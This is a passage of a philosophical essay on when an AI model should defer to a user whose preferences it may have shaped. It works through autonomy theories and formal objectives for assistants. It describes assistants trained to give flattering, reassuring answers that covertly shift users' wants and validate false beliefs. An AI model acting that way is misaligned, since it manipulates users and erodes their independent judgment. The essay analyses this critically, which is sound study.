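The philosopher Michael Bratman adds the condition that an action is a person's own only if it also fits her longer-term plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, people exist over time, and their plans help to make them more than a succession of mental states. This gives a plan a kind of authority that a passing desire lacks, even a passing second-order desire. Dana's January request looks like a plan, because she was deciding in advance how she wanted the assistant to treat her.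 Plans are also easier to observe than higher-order desires, since people announce them and write them down. But people often have good reason to drop a plan, and Bratman's condition does not obviously settle whether Dana's January plan still counts after she has dropped it.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural accounts of autonomy, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, with procedural ones. It argues that both treat autonomy as a fact about someone's mind and have trouble explaining how people claim it, dispute it and settle the dispute. An assistant that sorts its users' wants should take this criticism seriously. If it concludes that Dana doesn't really endorse her request, she should be able to dispute that conclusion.

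The three standards often agree. If an unwilling smoker hates his craving, values his health and has set a date for stopping, Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would all identify the desire to abstain as his own. An assistant would have much less justification for relying on one standard when the other two contradicted it.

### Asking users what they want to want

Nobody can see a second-order volition directly, and behaviour may conceal it. Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug, so a system that learned only from their behaviour would infer that they wanted the same thing. One way to tell them apart is to ask which desires they want to act on.

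Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay on Frankfurt and phones, distinguishes whether a person endorses her appetite for an app from whether she can act on that judgment, two questions that surveys tend to conflate. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to spend less time on their phones. That is evidence that many of them did not endorse their habit, but not that they couldn't change it. Endorsement is what matters when an assistant decides which wants to defer to.

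The closest work on assistants is *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people's reliance on language models for subjective questions about their own lives. The researchers trained models to answer less like an oracle and asked people to choose between the new answers and the original ones. People given no special instruction chose the less oracular answer 46% of the time, while those told to judge by self-discovery chose it 53% of the time. The majority preference switched, but the difference is small and the second result is only just statistically significant. The second preference is also not necessarily the one people endorse, because the researchers supplied the standard of self-discovery, and people can judge answers by it without wanting it to govern their own conversations. Asking participants which standard they would like the assistant to use would have tested this more directly.

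Some users volunteer their second-order desires. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who enjoyed talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and missed them after stopping, but regretted how much time they had spent there. One announced a final goodbye, and another called a post "a real plea for help". These teenagers resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. However, many of those who left did so after starting a job, returning to school or making friends, so their second-order desires may not have been why they left.

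People can feel dependent on a chatbot without wanting to stop using it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, feelings of dependence were associated with using chatbots to improve one's own abilities, a motive most people would presumably endorse. A questionnaire that measured only dependence would not distinguish these users from the teenagers who wanted to quit.

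### When people's answers and choices differ

What people say they want from an assistant often differs from what they reward. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI, but warns that they may not prefer truthful answers when they use it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested such statements with data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings as rough textual measures of the seven qualities.

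People can also be wrong about why they want something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants thought urgency was the main reason they wanted help with an email, but the effort an email required better predicted their choices. Afterwards, they mentioned urgency in 66% of cases, up from 20.3% before. The researchers suggest that needing help with an urgent email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort.

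On Frankfurt's theory, people's statements can be a better guide than their choices to which desires are their own, though an economist might trust the choices more. The unwilling addict takes the drug, but his statement that he wishes he didn't want it is the better guide to which desire is his own. So if a user says she cares about accuracy but gives higher ratings to well-formatted answers, she may not realise that formatting sways her, she may know and wish it didn't, or she may have exaggerated how much she cares about accuracy. Showing her the mismatch and asking whether she would like the assistant to follow her statement or her ratings would help to separate these possibilities.

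The form and timing of the question matter too. Chen and colleagues found that written comments were more informative than the survey scores. When people had written that they wanted briefer answers, length counted for less in their ratings, even if the comment came from a previous conversation, and it counted for more among people who had wanted more detail. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychological research in which quick judgments depend heavily on how fluent and coherent something seems, while later ones can take account of what happened next. Dana could say more about the value of last week's reassurance after speaking to her partner than she could just after reading it.

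A developer could also build reflection into the question. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a system that takes users through a reflective conversation before it learns what they value. Their answers should be more considered than a thumbs-up. But its designers also think that preferences take shape during reflection, so the system has some influence over the values it learns.

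### Letting people set their own limits

People may say that they want to cut down because it sounds responsible, so a more demanding test is whether they will accept a restriction on themselves. The best evidence comes from research on social media. In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded how long they used their phones. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

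The researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. Once someone reached her limit, the app closed, and in most cases she could not override this at once, because any change took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of the group set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

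A separate randomised treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks, which suggests that use is partly a habit. When asked to weigh this bonus against a fixed payment, 24% of people said they valued the bonus more because they wanted to give themselves a reason to cut down.

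The economists then used a model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This reduction is larger than the 22 minutes that the limits saved because, in the model, using an app today also increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, reports wide differences between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to reduce their use by more than a fifth.

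The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use at the beginning of the pandemic, and the surveys led them through setting limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without this guidance. Even so, keeping an inconvenient limit for weeks is much better evidence than ticking a box.

Setting a limit is still not quite evidence of a second-order volition. A rational wanton might also block the app because he wants to be awake for work tomorrow and sees that late-night scrolling would prevent it, without caring what kind of desire moves him. Hyperbolic discounting could produce the same behaviour. The limits show that people wanted, in advance, to act differently from how they expected to act. To find out whether they also rejected the desire to scroll, someone would have to ask them. The lack of a limit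 is even weaker evidence that a person endorses her habit, because she may never have thought about it or may be confident that she can stop without help.

The strictness of a limit affects what a user's response to it reveals about her wants. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a tool for controlling video use, reports that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but that designers struggle to find the right level of strictness. A user can abandon a limit at the first temptation if it is too easy to override, but she may refuse one that is too strict even though she would like to cut down.

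A similar experiment with assistants would have to restrict more than time, because Dana's difficulty is with the kind of answer she gets. Researchers could let users choose how much the assistant challenges them on personal matters, with any change taking effect the next day. They could record who chose to be challenged, who kept the setting after a bad evening, and what those who dropped it said about it a week later.

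In April, Dana would probably pass for a willing user in such an experiment. She says she is glad about the change, she doesn't think she uses the assistant too much, and she would choose the gentlest setting. Questions and limits can identify people whose habits conflict with what they want on reflection, but if the assistant's answers have also changed how Dana reflects, she may no longer have such a conflict.

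## When the user's reflection has also been shaped

By April, Dana's wish for reassurance may fit her second-order volitions, values and plans, but the assistant's answers may have helped produce both the wish and its fit with them. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through invented cases of brainwashing and brain surgery, which are far more extreme than what happened to Dana.

### The manipulation argument

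The argument against relying on this kind of fit, or harmony, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If harmony among a person's attitudes is enough for autonomy, then anyone whose attitudes are in harmony governs herself, however the harmony came about.
2. Someone else could install the whole harmony, including the attitudes she uses to judge her other attitudes.
3. A person whose harmony someone else installed does not govern herself.
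4. Therefore, harmony is not enough for autonomy.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth, in an example that Killmister retells in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*. Ann happily works long hours, while Beth values a rounded life and limits hers. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone secretly alter Beth's brain until her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard and as eagerly as Ann. Since the two women have the same attitudes, any account of autonomy that considers only attitudes implies that both are autonomous or that neither is. Most people want to say that only Ann is autonomous.

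Requiring harmony over a longer period, as Bratman's appeal to plans does, would not help, because a person's whole life could be both coherent and manipulated. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that severe conditioning could lead someone to keep developing her life along her brainwashers' lines for as long as nobody interfered.

Nobody can yet alter a brain the way the dean's helpers alter Beth's, but the second premise requires only that it be possible. The problem also arises for Dana even if the assistant has changed only one of her wishes and the standards by which she judges it.

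The third premise is more contentious than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out a related argument about free will, which says that a manipulated person does not act freely, and that someone whose actions are determined by ordinary causes is not relevantly different, so that person does not act freely either. Anyone who accepts the third premise but thinks people can govern themselves even when ordinary causes determine their actions has to find a relevant difference between Beth and the rest of us, even though none of us chose the attitudes we started with.

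### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt denies that any such difference is needed, at least for freedom and moral responsibility. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His only other condition is that the person's desires and attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. This excludes a stray urge that clashes with everything else about him, but not Beth's new devotion to work, because the dean had the rest of her changed to match. The condition has the odd result that a thoroughly manipulated person can count as free and responsible when a clumsily manipulated one does not.

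The reply still has some force. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, considers another of Mele's cases, in which covert manipulation turns a woman into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, we may reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to the ill will an action expresses, and she bears her victim ill will however she came by it. Many people disagree. Cyr (2018) notes in *Carving a Life From Legacy* that we may doubt a criminal acted freely once we learn that someone had recently brainwashed him into thinking the crime was the best thing to do.

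Even if Talbert is right about blame, that doesn't settle when to defer to someone's attitudes. To blame his attacker, a victim may need to know only how the attacker is disposed towards him now. The dean, however, wants to use Beth's attitudes to justify giving her more work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accepting that manipulated people can be free and responsible as biting "a fairly large bullet". The view is even harder to accept when it is applied to deference. If the origin of a desire never matters, the dean respects Beth's autonomy whenever he gives her the extra seminars she now asks for. Frankfurt could say that the dean wronged her by having her brain altered, but that wrong would have ended with the operation, and the dean could rightfully enjoy everything he gained from it.

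In Dana's case there was no operation, and it is hard to find a single answer that wronged her. If the history of her wish is also irrelevant, there is nothing to object to. That conclusion seems unacceptable in a theory of deference, even if Frankfurt's view is right about responsibility.

### Would she have resisted?

Christman's alternative is to look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in simpler words are these:

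- the person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

"Minimally rational" is a low standard that mainly excludes plainly contradictory beliefs and circular preferences. Beth's devotion to work fails the first condition, because she would surely have resisted the operation if she had known about it.

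The test concerns how a desire was formed, so a person can pass or fail it whether or not she approves of the desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who endorses a desire but not the way others forced him to develop it. A woman may now love playing the piano even though her parents made her practise and she fought them every evening. It would be strange to say that this love is not her own because she once resisted practising.

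The timing of the question also matters. The 1991 test applies to the person while the desire is developing. In later work, Killmister explains, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it in light of its history. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, objects that her answer depends on her present state of mind, which a manipulator may have changed. In April, for example, Dana would probably not feel alienated from her desire.

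The earlier version works better, but it has trouble with slow change. If Dana had paid attention each week, in mid-February she would have compared that week's answers with the previous week's, using standards that had already softened a little. She might have accepted every step, even if in January she would have refused the whole series.

The second condition could fill this gap if we knew what counts as inhibiting self-reflection. Killmister reports that Christman's examples include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of basic education. Killmister complains that Christman also mentions manipulation without explaining what it is. Months of sympathetic answers do not resemble any of the first three, but they might still make it harder for Dana to think critically about her relationship.

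Christman is reluctant to list forbidden processes. Whatever process someone says destroys autonomy, he replies that he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A realistic example is a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove her craving.

Mele does specify a kind of process, but he makes an exception for cases like the smoker's. On his 1995 account, a person does not hold an attitude autonomously if all four of these conditions are met. First, the attitude came from outside in a way that bypassed her capacities for reflection and judgment. Second, she cannot in practice get rid of it or weaken it. Third, she did not arrange the bypassing herself. Fourth, she has never had other attitudes that would support it, apart from any that she acquired in the same way and cannot shed. Beth's case appears to meet all four conditions, but the smoker's does not meet the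 third because the smoker arranged the bypassing.

This account protects people against the dean, but it less clearly protects Dana. She read every answer and thought about it, so it is hard to say that the assistant bypassed her judgment, even if the material it gave her was one-sided. Mele's more recent condition for moral responsibility concerns manipulation that transforms someone's values "suddenly and radically", and Dana's values did not change that way between January and April.

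### Influence that works only if hidden

A person's wants can also change without her noticing, even when nobody manipulates her. The philosopher Jon Elster, whose work Colburn (2011) discusses in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, took his main example from the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, which he formed by adjusting his wants to what seems available. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy.

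Elster thinks that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy but that character planning need not. Colburn agrees but finds his explanation circular. Elster treats autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left once we remove the desires that bad mechanisms have shaped, so he cannot use autonomy to explain why those mechanisms are bad. The fox's change of mind was unconscious, but that alone doesn't make it a threat to autonomy. We don't normally decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those desires undermine our autonomy.

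Colburn proposes that the trouble is covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as she does not know that it does. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience leave their seats wanting ice cream and believe that they want it because it is delicious. If the manager tells them what he did, some may stop wanting it. Others may still want it, but now for reasons of their own, so the hidden frames no longer fully explain their desire. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them.

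Colburn's account is especially useful for thinking about an assistant whose influence no one intended, because nobody deceived the fox. Dana may even resemble the fox. Once the assistant had stopped challenging her, it no longer satisfied her wish to be challenged, and losing that wish would have been one way to stop missing the challenge.

Whether the assistant's influence was covert depends on how the reassurance worked. When the assistant told Dana that she had not been unreasonable, she presumably took this as a judgment about her quarrel. It would have comforted her much less if she had known that training had favoured such answers whatever had happened in the quarrel, so to that extent the influence was covert. But a kind tone can soothe someone who knows exactly why it is kind, such as a caller to a helpline. If Dana came to prefer comfort mainly because of the tone, the influence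 would pass Colburn's test.

### When the judge is a product of the process

Telling Dana all this and asking whether she still wants reassurance may not be a fair test, because the assistant may also have shaped her answer. Christman describes a test like this, proposed by the philosopher Robert Young, which counts a desire as autonomous if we still identify with it after becoming aware of the processes that produced it. But Christman points out that conditioning might be strong enough to control how someone responds to the disclosure. A cult can teach its members that outsiders will call them brainwashed, so that hearing it confirms their faith. Dana might respond that her assistant's training had made it kind, and that kindness was what she had needed.

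This objection is also a problem for Christman's own view. Killmister considers Meredith, a young woman who decides to get breast implants after her older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. If Meredith has fully absorbed the norms of beauty she grew up with, she may approve of the upbringing that taught her those norms, and feel no alienation when she learns where her desire came from.

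Killmister defends Christman by distinguishing two cases. If Meredith's upbringing shaped only some of her values, she can use the others to examine the norms, and if she reconciles those norms with everything else she believes, they have become hers. If her upbringing shaped all her values, she has no separate, uninfluenced self on whose behalf we could reject them. Claiming otherwise means believing in a self that existed before any social influence, an idea most of Christman's critics also reject.

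The first part of this defence gives hope for Dana, since three months of answers cannot have replaced her whole outlook. She may still value honesty, and she may remember that she tends to explain away what troubles her. But this helps only if she compares her new wish with what she still values and knows about herself. If she does that by talking to the assistant, it may also give her a way to reconcile them. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study kept the false beliefs Claude had validated and thanked it for them. The second part of the defence is harder to accept, because it implies that Beth becomes autonomous again once the dean has changed enough of her.

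If Dana's approval may itself be a product of the influence, we need evidence that does not depend on it. Colburn's test can provide some, because it concerns what explains a person's want, which may differ from what she says about it. Researchers could tell half of a group of new users, plainly and repeatedly, that the assistant's training had favoured comforting answers regardless of the facts. If, three months later, fewer of the informed users than of the others had lost their wish to be challenged, the influence must have depended partly on users not knowing about the training.

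The opposite result would not show that the assistant leaves users' independence intact. Earlier experiments found that warnings about flattery changed how people saw an assistant but not how much it influenced their judgment. If warnings also fail to reduce an assistant's influence on desires, that influence is not covert in Colburn's sense, but people who know about it still cannot easily prevent it. Colburn claims only that covert influence is enough to undermine independence, and leaves open whether other things undermine it too.

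### Nobody consents to her upbringing

A test strict enough to rule out what Dana's assistant did may also rule out how she was brought up. Killmister raises this objection to Mele. Parents teach children to respect reasons and evidence before the children can reason about whether to do so, so the teaching bypasses capacities they do not yet have. Most of us could not give up that respect now if we tried. As adults we may endorse it, but only by relying on that same respect for reasons.

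Killmister's example is Julie, who hears the same suggestion as Meredith and ends the relationship. Suppose that Julie's parents taught her early that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, and that she can't now give up this belief. Killmister argues that Julie is not acting autonomously on Mele's conditions, and that her careful reasoning makes no difference because her parents instilled her way of reasoning too.

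Mele counts undeveloped capacities as bypassed, so he cannot excuse Julie's parents because she was too young to reason. He is right to count them, since the same excuse would cover the parents in one of his own cases, who frighten their child with such vivid descriptions of hell that she can never afterwards question her religion.

A better way to tell the two upbringings apart may be to look at what each leaves the child able to do. Weimer argues for a requirement of this kind, starting from Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin for her research. She later finds the experiment more dangerous than she had thought and decides to stop, but she can't. Nothing was wrong with how she acquired her desire for heroin, but she has still lost control of it. Weimer adds a second addict who could give up heroin if she decided to, but who can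 no longer think seriously about whether she should.

A person who cannot at present change their mind may still be autonomous. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could not abandon his views. Weimer thinks someone like this can still govern himself, provided he could recognise evidence that called for reconsidering and act on what he concluded. If someone had given Luther reliable proof that the passages he relied on were forgeries, and he could not take it in, we would start to doubt that he controlled his convictions.

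Suppose a friend shows Dana a message proving that her partner has lied to her about something serious. If she can take it in and reconsider what she wants from the assistant, her preference for comfort is still under her control in Weimer's sense. It would be worrying if she brought the message to the assistant, felt better, and never thought about it again.

### Four kinds of influence

The table shows, for four cases, whether the resulting want would count as the person's own on each account's test. In the first, a teacher's enthusiasm and good experiments give a sixteen-year-old pupil a love of chemistry. In the second, which is another of Crisp's examples, an advertiser sells a cosmetic by playing on an unconscious desire for adventure. In the third, a cult cuts a recruit off from her friends, wears her down and converts her. The fourth is the case of Dana's assistant.

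| Influence | Attitudes in harmony | No resistance if she had attended | Not both bypassed and stuck | No covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertiser | Yes, if she endorses the want | Depends on the buyer | Yes, as she can easily change brands | No |
| Cult | Yes, once she has fully converted | No, if isolation and exhaustion inhibited her reflection | No | No |
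| Dana's assistant | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Partly |

The teacher's influence passes all four tests, as it should on any reasonable account. His pupil can learn that he set out to make chemistry exciting and still love the subject, because the experiments really were interesting. A successful cult's influence passes only the harmony test.

The other three accounts differ on the advertiser. According to Crisp, nobody would buy the cosmetic if the advertisement simply asked whether she had a sense of adventure and told her to use this brand. The appeal is covert because it would be ridiculous if it were explicit. But the buyer can switch brands tomorrow, and many buyers would not mind much if they found out how the advertisement had influenced them. An account that ignored how deep an influence goes and how long it lasts would not distinguish selling someone a lipstick from converting her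 to a religion.

Dana's assistant does not clearly fail any of the tests. It talks to her and gives reasons, as the teacher does, but part of its appeal would disappear if it were explained, as with the advertiser. In both of those cases, though, someone had an aim that a critic could examine. Nobody intended the change in Dana, so a rule against manipulation would not cover it if the rule required a manipulator.

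### Requiring certain values or self-trust

Some philosophers add requirements for autonomy that don't depend on the person's own standards. On these substantive accounts, some values or attitudes are incompatible with autonomy, however well they fit with the person's others. Natalie Stoljar, whose view Killmister discusses, argues that women are not autonomous when they act on false and oppressive norms. If Meredith believes that her worth depends on her breasts, her belief is false whether or not she can see this, so it fails Stoljar's test whatever she was brought up to think.

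This avoids the circularity, but only by letting someone else decide which norms are false and oppressive. An assistant that applied this test could not be neutral between ways of life. It might give career advice to a woman who wants to be an engineer but question the same request from a woman who wants to obey her husband. Killmister raises a different objection, arguing that Stoljar never explains how a false or oppressive belief interferes with governing oneself, and so merely defines autonomy as freedom from oppressive socialisation.

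Andrea Westlund's requirement is less restrictive. She thinks autonomous people must be ready to answer for their choices with reasons of their own. Her example of someone who fails this requirement is a wife who does whatever her husband wants because he wants it, and who can explain her actions only by citing his reasons. Similarly, it would be a bad sign if Dana could only repeat what the assistant said when a friend asked why her partner's behaviour no longer bothered her.

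But Westlund's test also counts against people who end an argument by quoting scripture, and Killmister objects that people often have nothing more to say in defense of their foundational beliefs. The test is also too easy to pass, because people are good at finding reasons for what they do and an assistant can supply even better ones. Killmister recounts an old report of a man who followed a hypnotist's instructions to wrap a flowerpot in a cloth after waking, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. When asked why, he said that the plant had looked cold and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his idea.

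On relational accounts, a person's ability to govern herself depends partly on her relations with other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these accounts require self-respect and self-trust, which other people can prevent her from developing and which she can also lose even if no one does anything to her. This requirement is more neutral than Stoljar's, because a nun who has promised obedience and an entrepreneur may both trust their own judgment.

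Still, self-trust is not a fully independent check, because influence can produce it too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering answers made people more certain that they had been right in a quarrel. Dana may trust her own judgment more in April than she did in January only because the assistant kept agreeing with it. To be useful, her self-trust would have to hold up under disagreement, and she can develop that kind only if someone sometimes disagrees with her.

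### Marks of acceptable influence

None of these accounts is satisfactory alone, but together they suggest four marks of influence that leaves a person's wants her own:

- it works by reasons that she can inspect;
- it survives disclosure of how it works;
- she can reverse it;
- it leaves her other sources of judgment in place.

The dean denied Beth reasons she could inspect. If the assistant suggests that Dana's partner was short with her because he had slept badly, she can ask him or remember whether he did. But she can't inspect what the assistant left out, or notice that its answers have been growing gentler since January. Small children can't inspect reasons at all, so we have to judge an upbringing partly by whether it later allows them to question what it taught.

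Disclosure has to include the actual cause of the assistant's behaviour. A notice that an assistant may sometimes be too agreeable barely explains to Dana why it agreed with her last night. She would need to know that its training had favoured comforting users whether or not they were in the right. Any influence that ends once she knows this depended on her ignorance, though some influence that persists will still be bad for her.

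By Weimer's standard, an influence on Dana is reversible if she could recognise a good reason to reconsider and then act on it, even if that would be hard. She might try the assistant's original, more challenging manner for a few weeks and see whether she still prefers the gentle one. This is better than asking her to imagine the difference, although the challenging answers would influence her too.

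The fourth mark matters most when the influence may have changed a user's standards, because she then needs someone whose standards it has not changed. Cults deliberately cut their members off from such people. An assistant can have a weaker version of the same effect just by being easier to talk to than her friends are. In April Dana still has the friend who asked why she had changed. That friend remembers what Dana was like in January, and the assistant's answers can't have softened the friend's opinion of Dana's partner.

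## When earlier and later preferences conflict

Dana wanted her assistant to challenge her in January and to reassure her in April. Even if both wishes were her own, an assistant would still have to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in the case of Alice, who for health reasons told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, and later told it to order her fast food anyway.

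### The case for each Alice

Alice gave her first instruction for exactly this situation. If the assistant drops it as soon as she asks, she can't use the assistant to restrain herself. People have long tried to bind their later selves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. In medicine, a Ulysses contract has the same purpose. A woman with bipolar disorder who knows that she refuses treatment whenever she becomes manic may ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her anyway. Some people put such requests in a psychiatric advance directive, a document that sets out how they want doctors to treat them in a future mental health crisis.

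The later Alice also has a good case, because she is the one who will eat the meal or go without it. She may know things that the earlier Alice did not, such as that her latest test results were normal or that a month of strict dieting has made her miserable. If the assistant gives her new request no weight, she cannot revise her earlier decision.

It helps to ask whether the change will last. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will again prefer to have stayed for five. An app that logs him off after five minutes gives him nearly what he wants, though he has to install it. We readily side with the earlier self here, perhaps because the new preference is brief and depends on being logged on. But some changes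 last, as when a person becomes a parent or moves to another country, and then this reason for siding with the earlier self doesn't apply. Pettigrew objects to always sticking to the plan that looked best at the outset, because nobody who did so could ever act on a new preference, a problem he calls the "dead hand of the past".

If Alice wants fast food at ten in the evening and regrets it by morning, her preference in the morning agrees with her earlier instruction. If she has wanted to relax her diet for months, the instruction doesn't have that support. The assistant can't know that evening how she will feel the next day, but it may know how she felt after similar evenings. Dana's wish for reassurance has lasted for weeks, so it doesn't look like a passing temptation.

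### The nobleman's promise

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives a reason to side with an earlier self even when the change is lasting and the later self is thinking clearly. In its example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so if he loses them, he wants her to think of the man who asks for her consent as someone else. Years later, he changes his mind and asks her to consent.

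Normally, a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. A smoker who told a friend to withhold his cigarettes might not release her by begging for them, because addiction clouds his judgment. The nobleman's judgment is not clouded, yet Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because the man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her. This fits a view on which a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which vary in strength. When they become weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self, as we speak of medieval and modern England. Parfit claims only that this view makes the wife's belief more plausible.

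The view can also favor the later self. Parfit thinks I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but can plausibly bind only my own present self. So the nobleman's wife may still owe something to the young man, even if his middle-aged self is not bound by any of the young man's commitments.

An assistant that promised to refuse Alice's requests would be in the wife's position, but the argument gives it little reason to keep refusing. The Alice who wants fast food shares nearly all her memories, plans and character with the Alice who asked for help, and the same is true of Dana in January and Dana in April. We may also sympathize with the wife partly because the peasants will lose the land if she gives in. If the young man had made her promise to keep him a vegetarian, and she refused him meat for the rest of his life, she would seem less admirable.

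### Serving the preferences a person started with

Besides objectives that use a person's ratings at the moment, at the end or for the next answer alone, Carroll and colleagues compare five others. The first uses only her initial preferences. In the notation of their formal model, where θ₀ is the person's evaluative state at the start, the assistant maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀).

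The assistant would keep refusing Alice fast food, because the Alice who gave the instruction would approve. This objective is appealing because her later preferences don't affect the score, so the assistant seems to gain nothing by changing what she wants.

An assistant that aims to serve a user's initial preferences can lock them in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then he will repeat the same ones. This objective can even reward preventing people from finding out what they like. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot partner that serves her initial preferences would block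 her from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score, because she might come to enjoy adding it.

An assistant can also serve someone's initial preferences by moving him away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example about Derek from Parfit's later work. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it until his assistant encourages him. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

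Derek lost his ambition once he had fulfilled it. The assistant arguably did what he asked, since he accepted the risk of unhappiness, but satisfying a preference does not preserve it. An assistant that only satisfies preferences does not protect its users from being changed.

### Taking the assistant's influence away

Another standard lets a person's preferences change, but counts only the changes that would have happened without the assistant. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the assistant maximises the expected value of

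Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

At each step, the assistant scores its action by every evaluative state the person might have been in without its influence, weighting each state by its probability. This avoids the crudest kind of lock-in. For example, if Alice would have become less strict about her diet by now anyway, the assistant can be less strict about it.

But Alice asked for help because she did not trust herself to keep to her diet alone. If her resolve would have faded within a week without the assistant, then under this standard the assistant should give up after a week. That ignores that a person may reasonably want to become better than she would have been unaided. The standard would not protect Derek either. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition and done nothing about it, so an assistant following the standard would still make him a poet.

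A stricter standard forbids influence outright. The assistant maximises real-time reward, serving whatever the person prefers at each moment, but it may use only policies for which

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

This is attractive because an assistant can more safely defer to a want it had no part in producing. It also leaves Derek alone. But the equation rules out a great deal. An evaluative state includes a person's beliefs, so an assistant that told Alice something new about cholesterol could break the rule by making her care more about her diet. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. A teacher who followed this rule could not teach a pupil to love chemistry.

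### Idealising the user

An assistant might instead serve the preferences a person would have under better conditions. It picks a privileged evaluative state, θ*, and maximises the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*).

Carroll and colleagues connect this with two proposals. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed evaluating things as an all-knowing ideal observer would. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The proposals are appealing because a rested and well-informed Alice seems a better guide to what she wants than an Alice who asks for fast food because she is tired and has forgotten what her doctor said.

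This standard would be sound if someone picked the right θ*, but no assistant can put Alice into an all-knowing state and collect her ratings, so someone has to decide what she would want in that state. She might be stricter about her health, or decide that she had been worrying too much and should enjoy her dinner.

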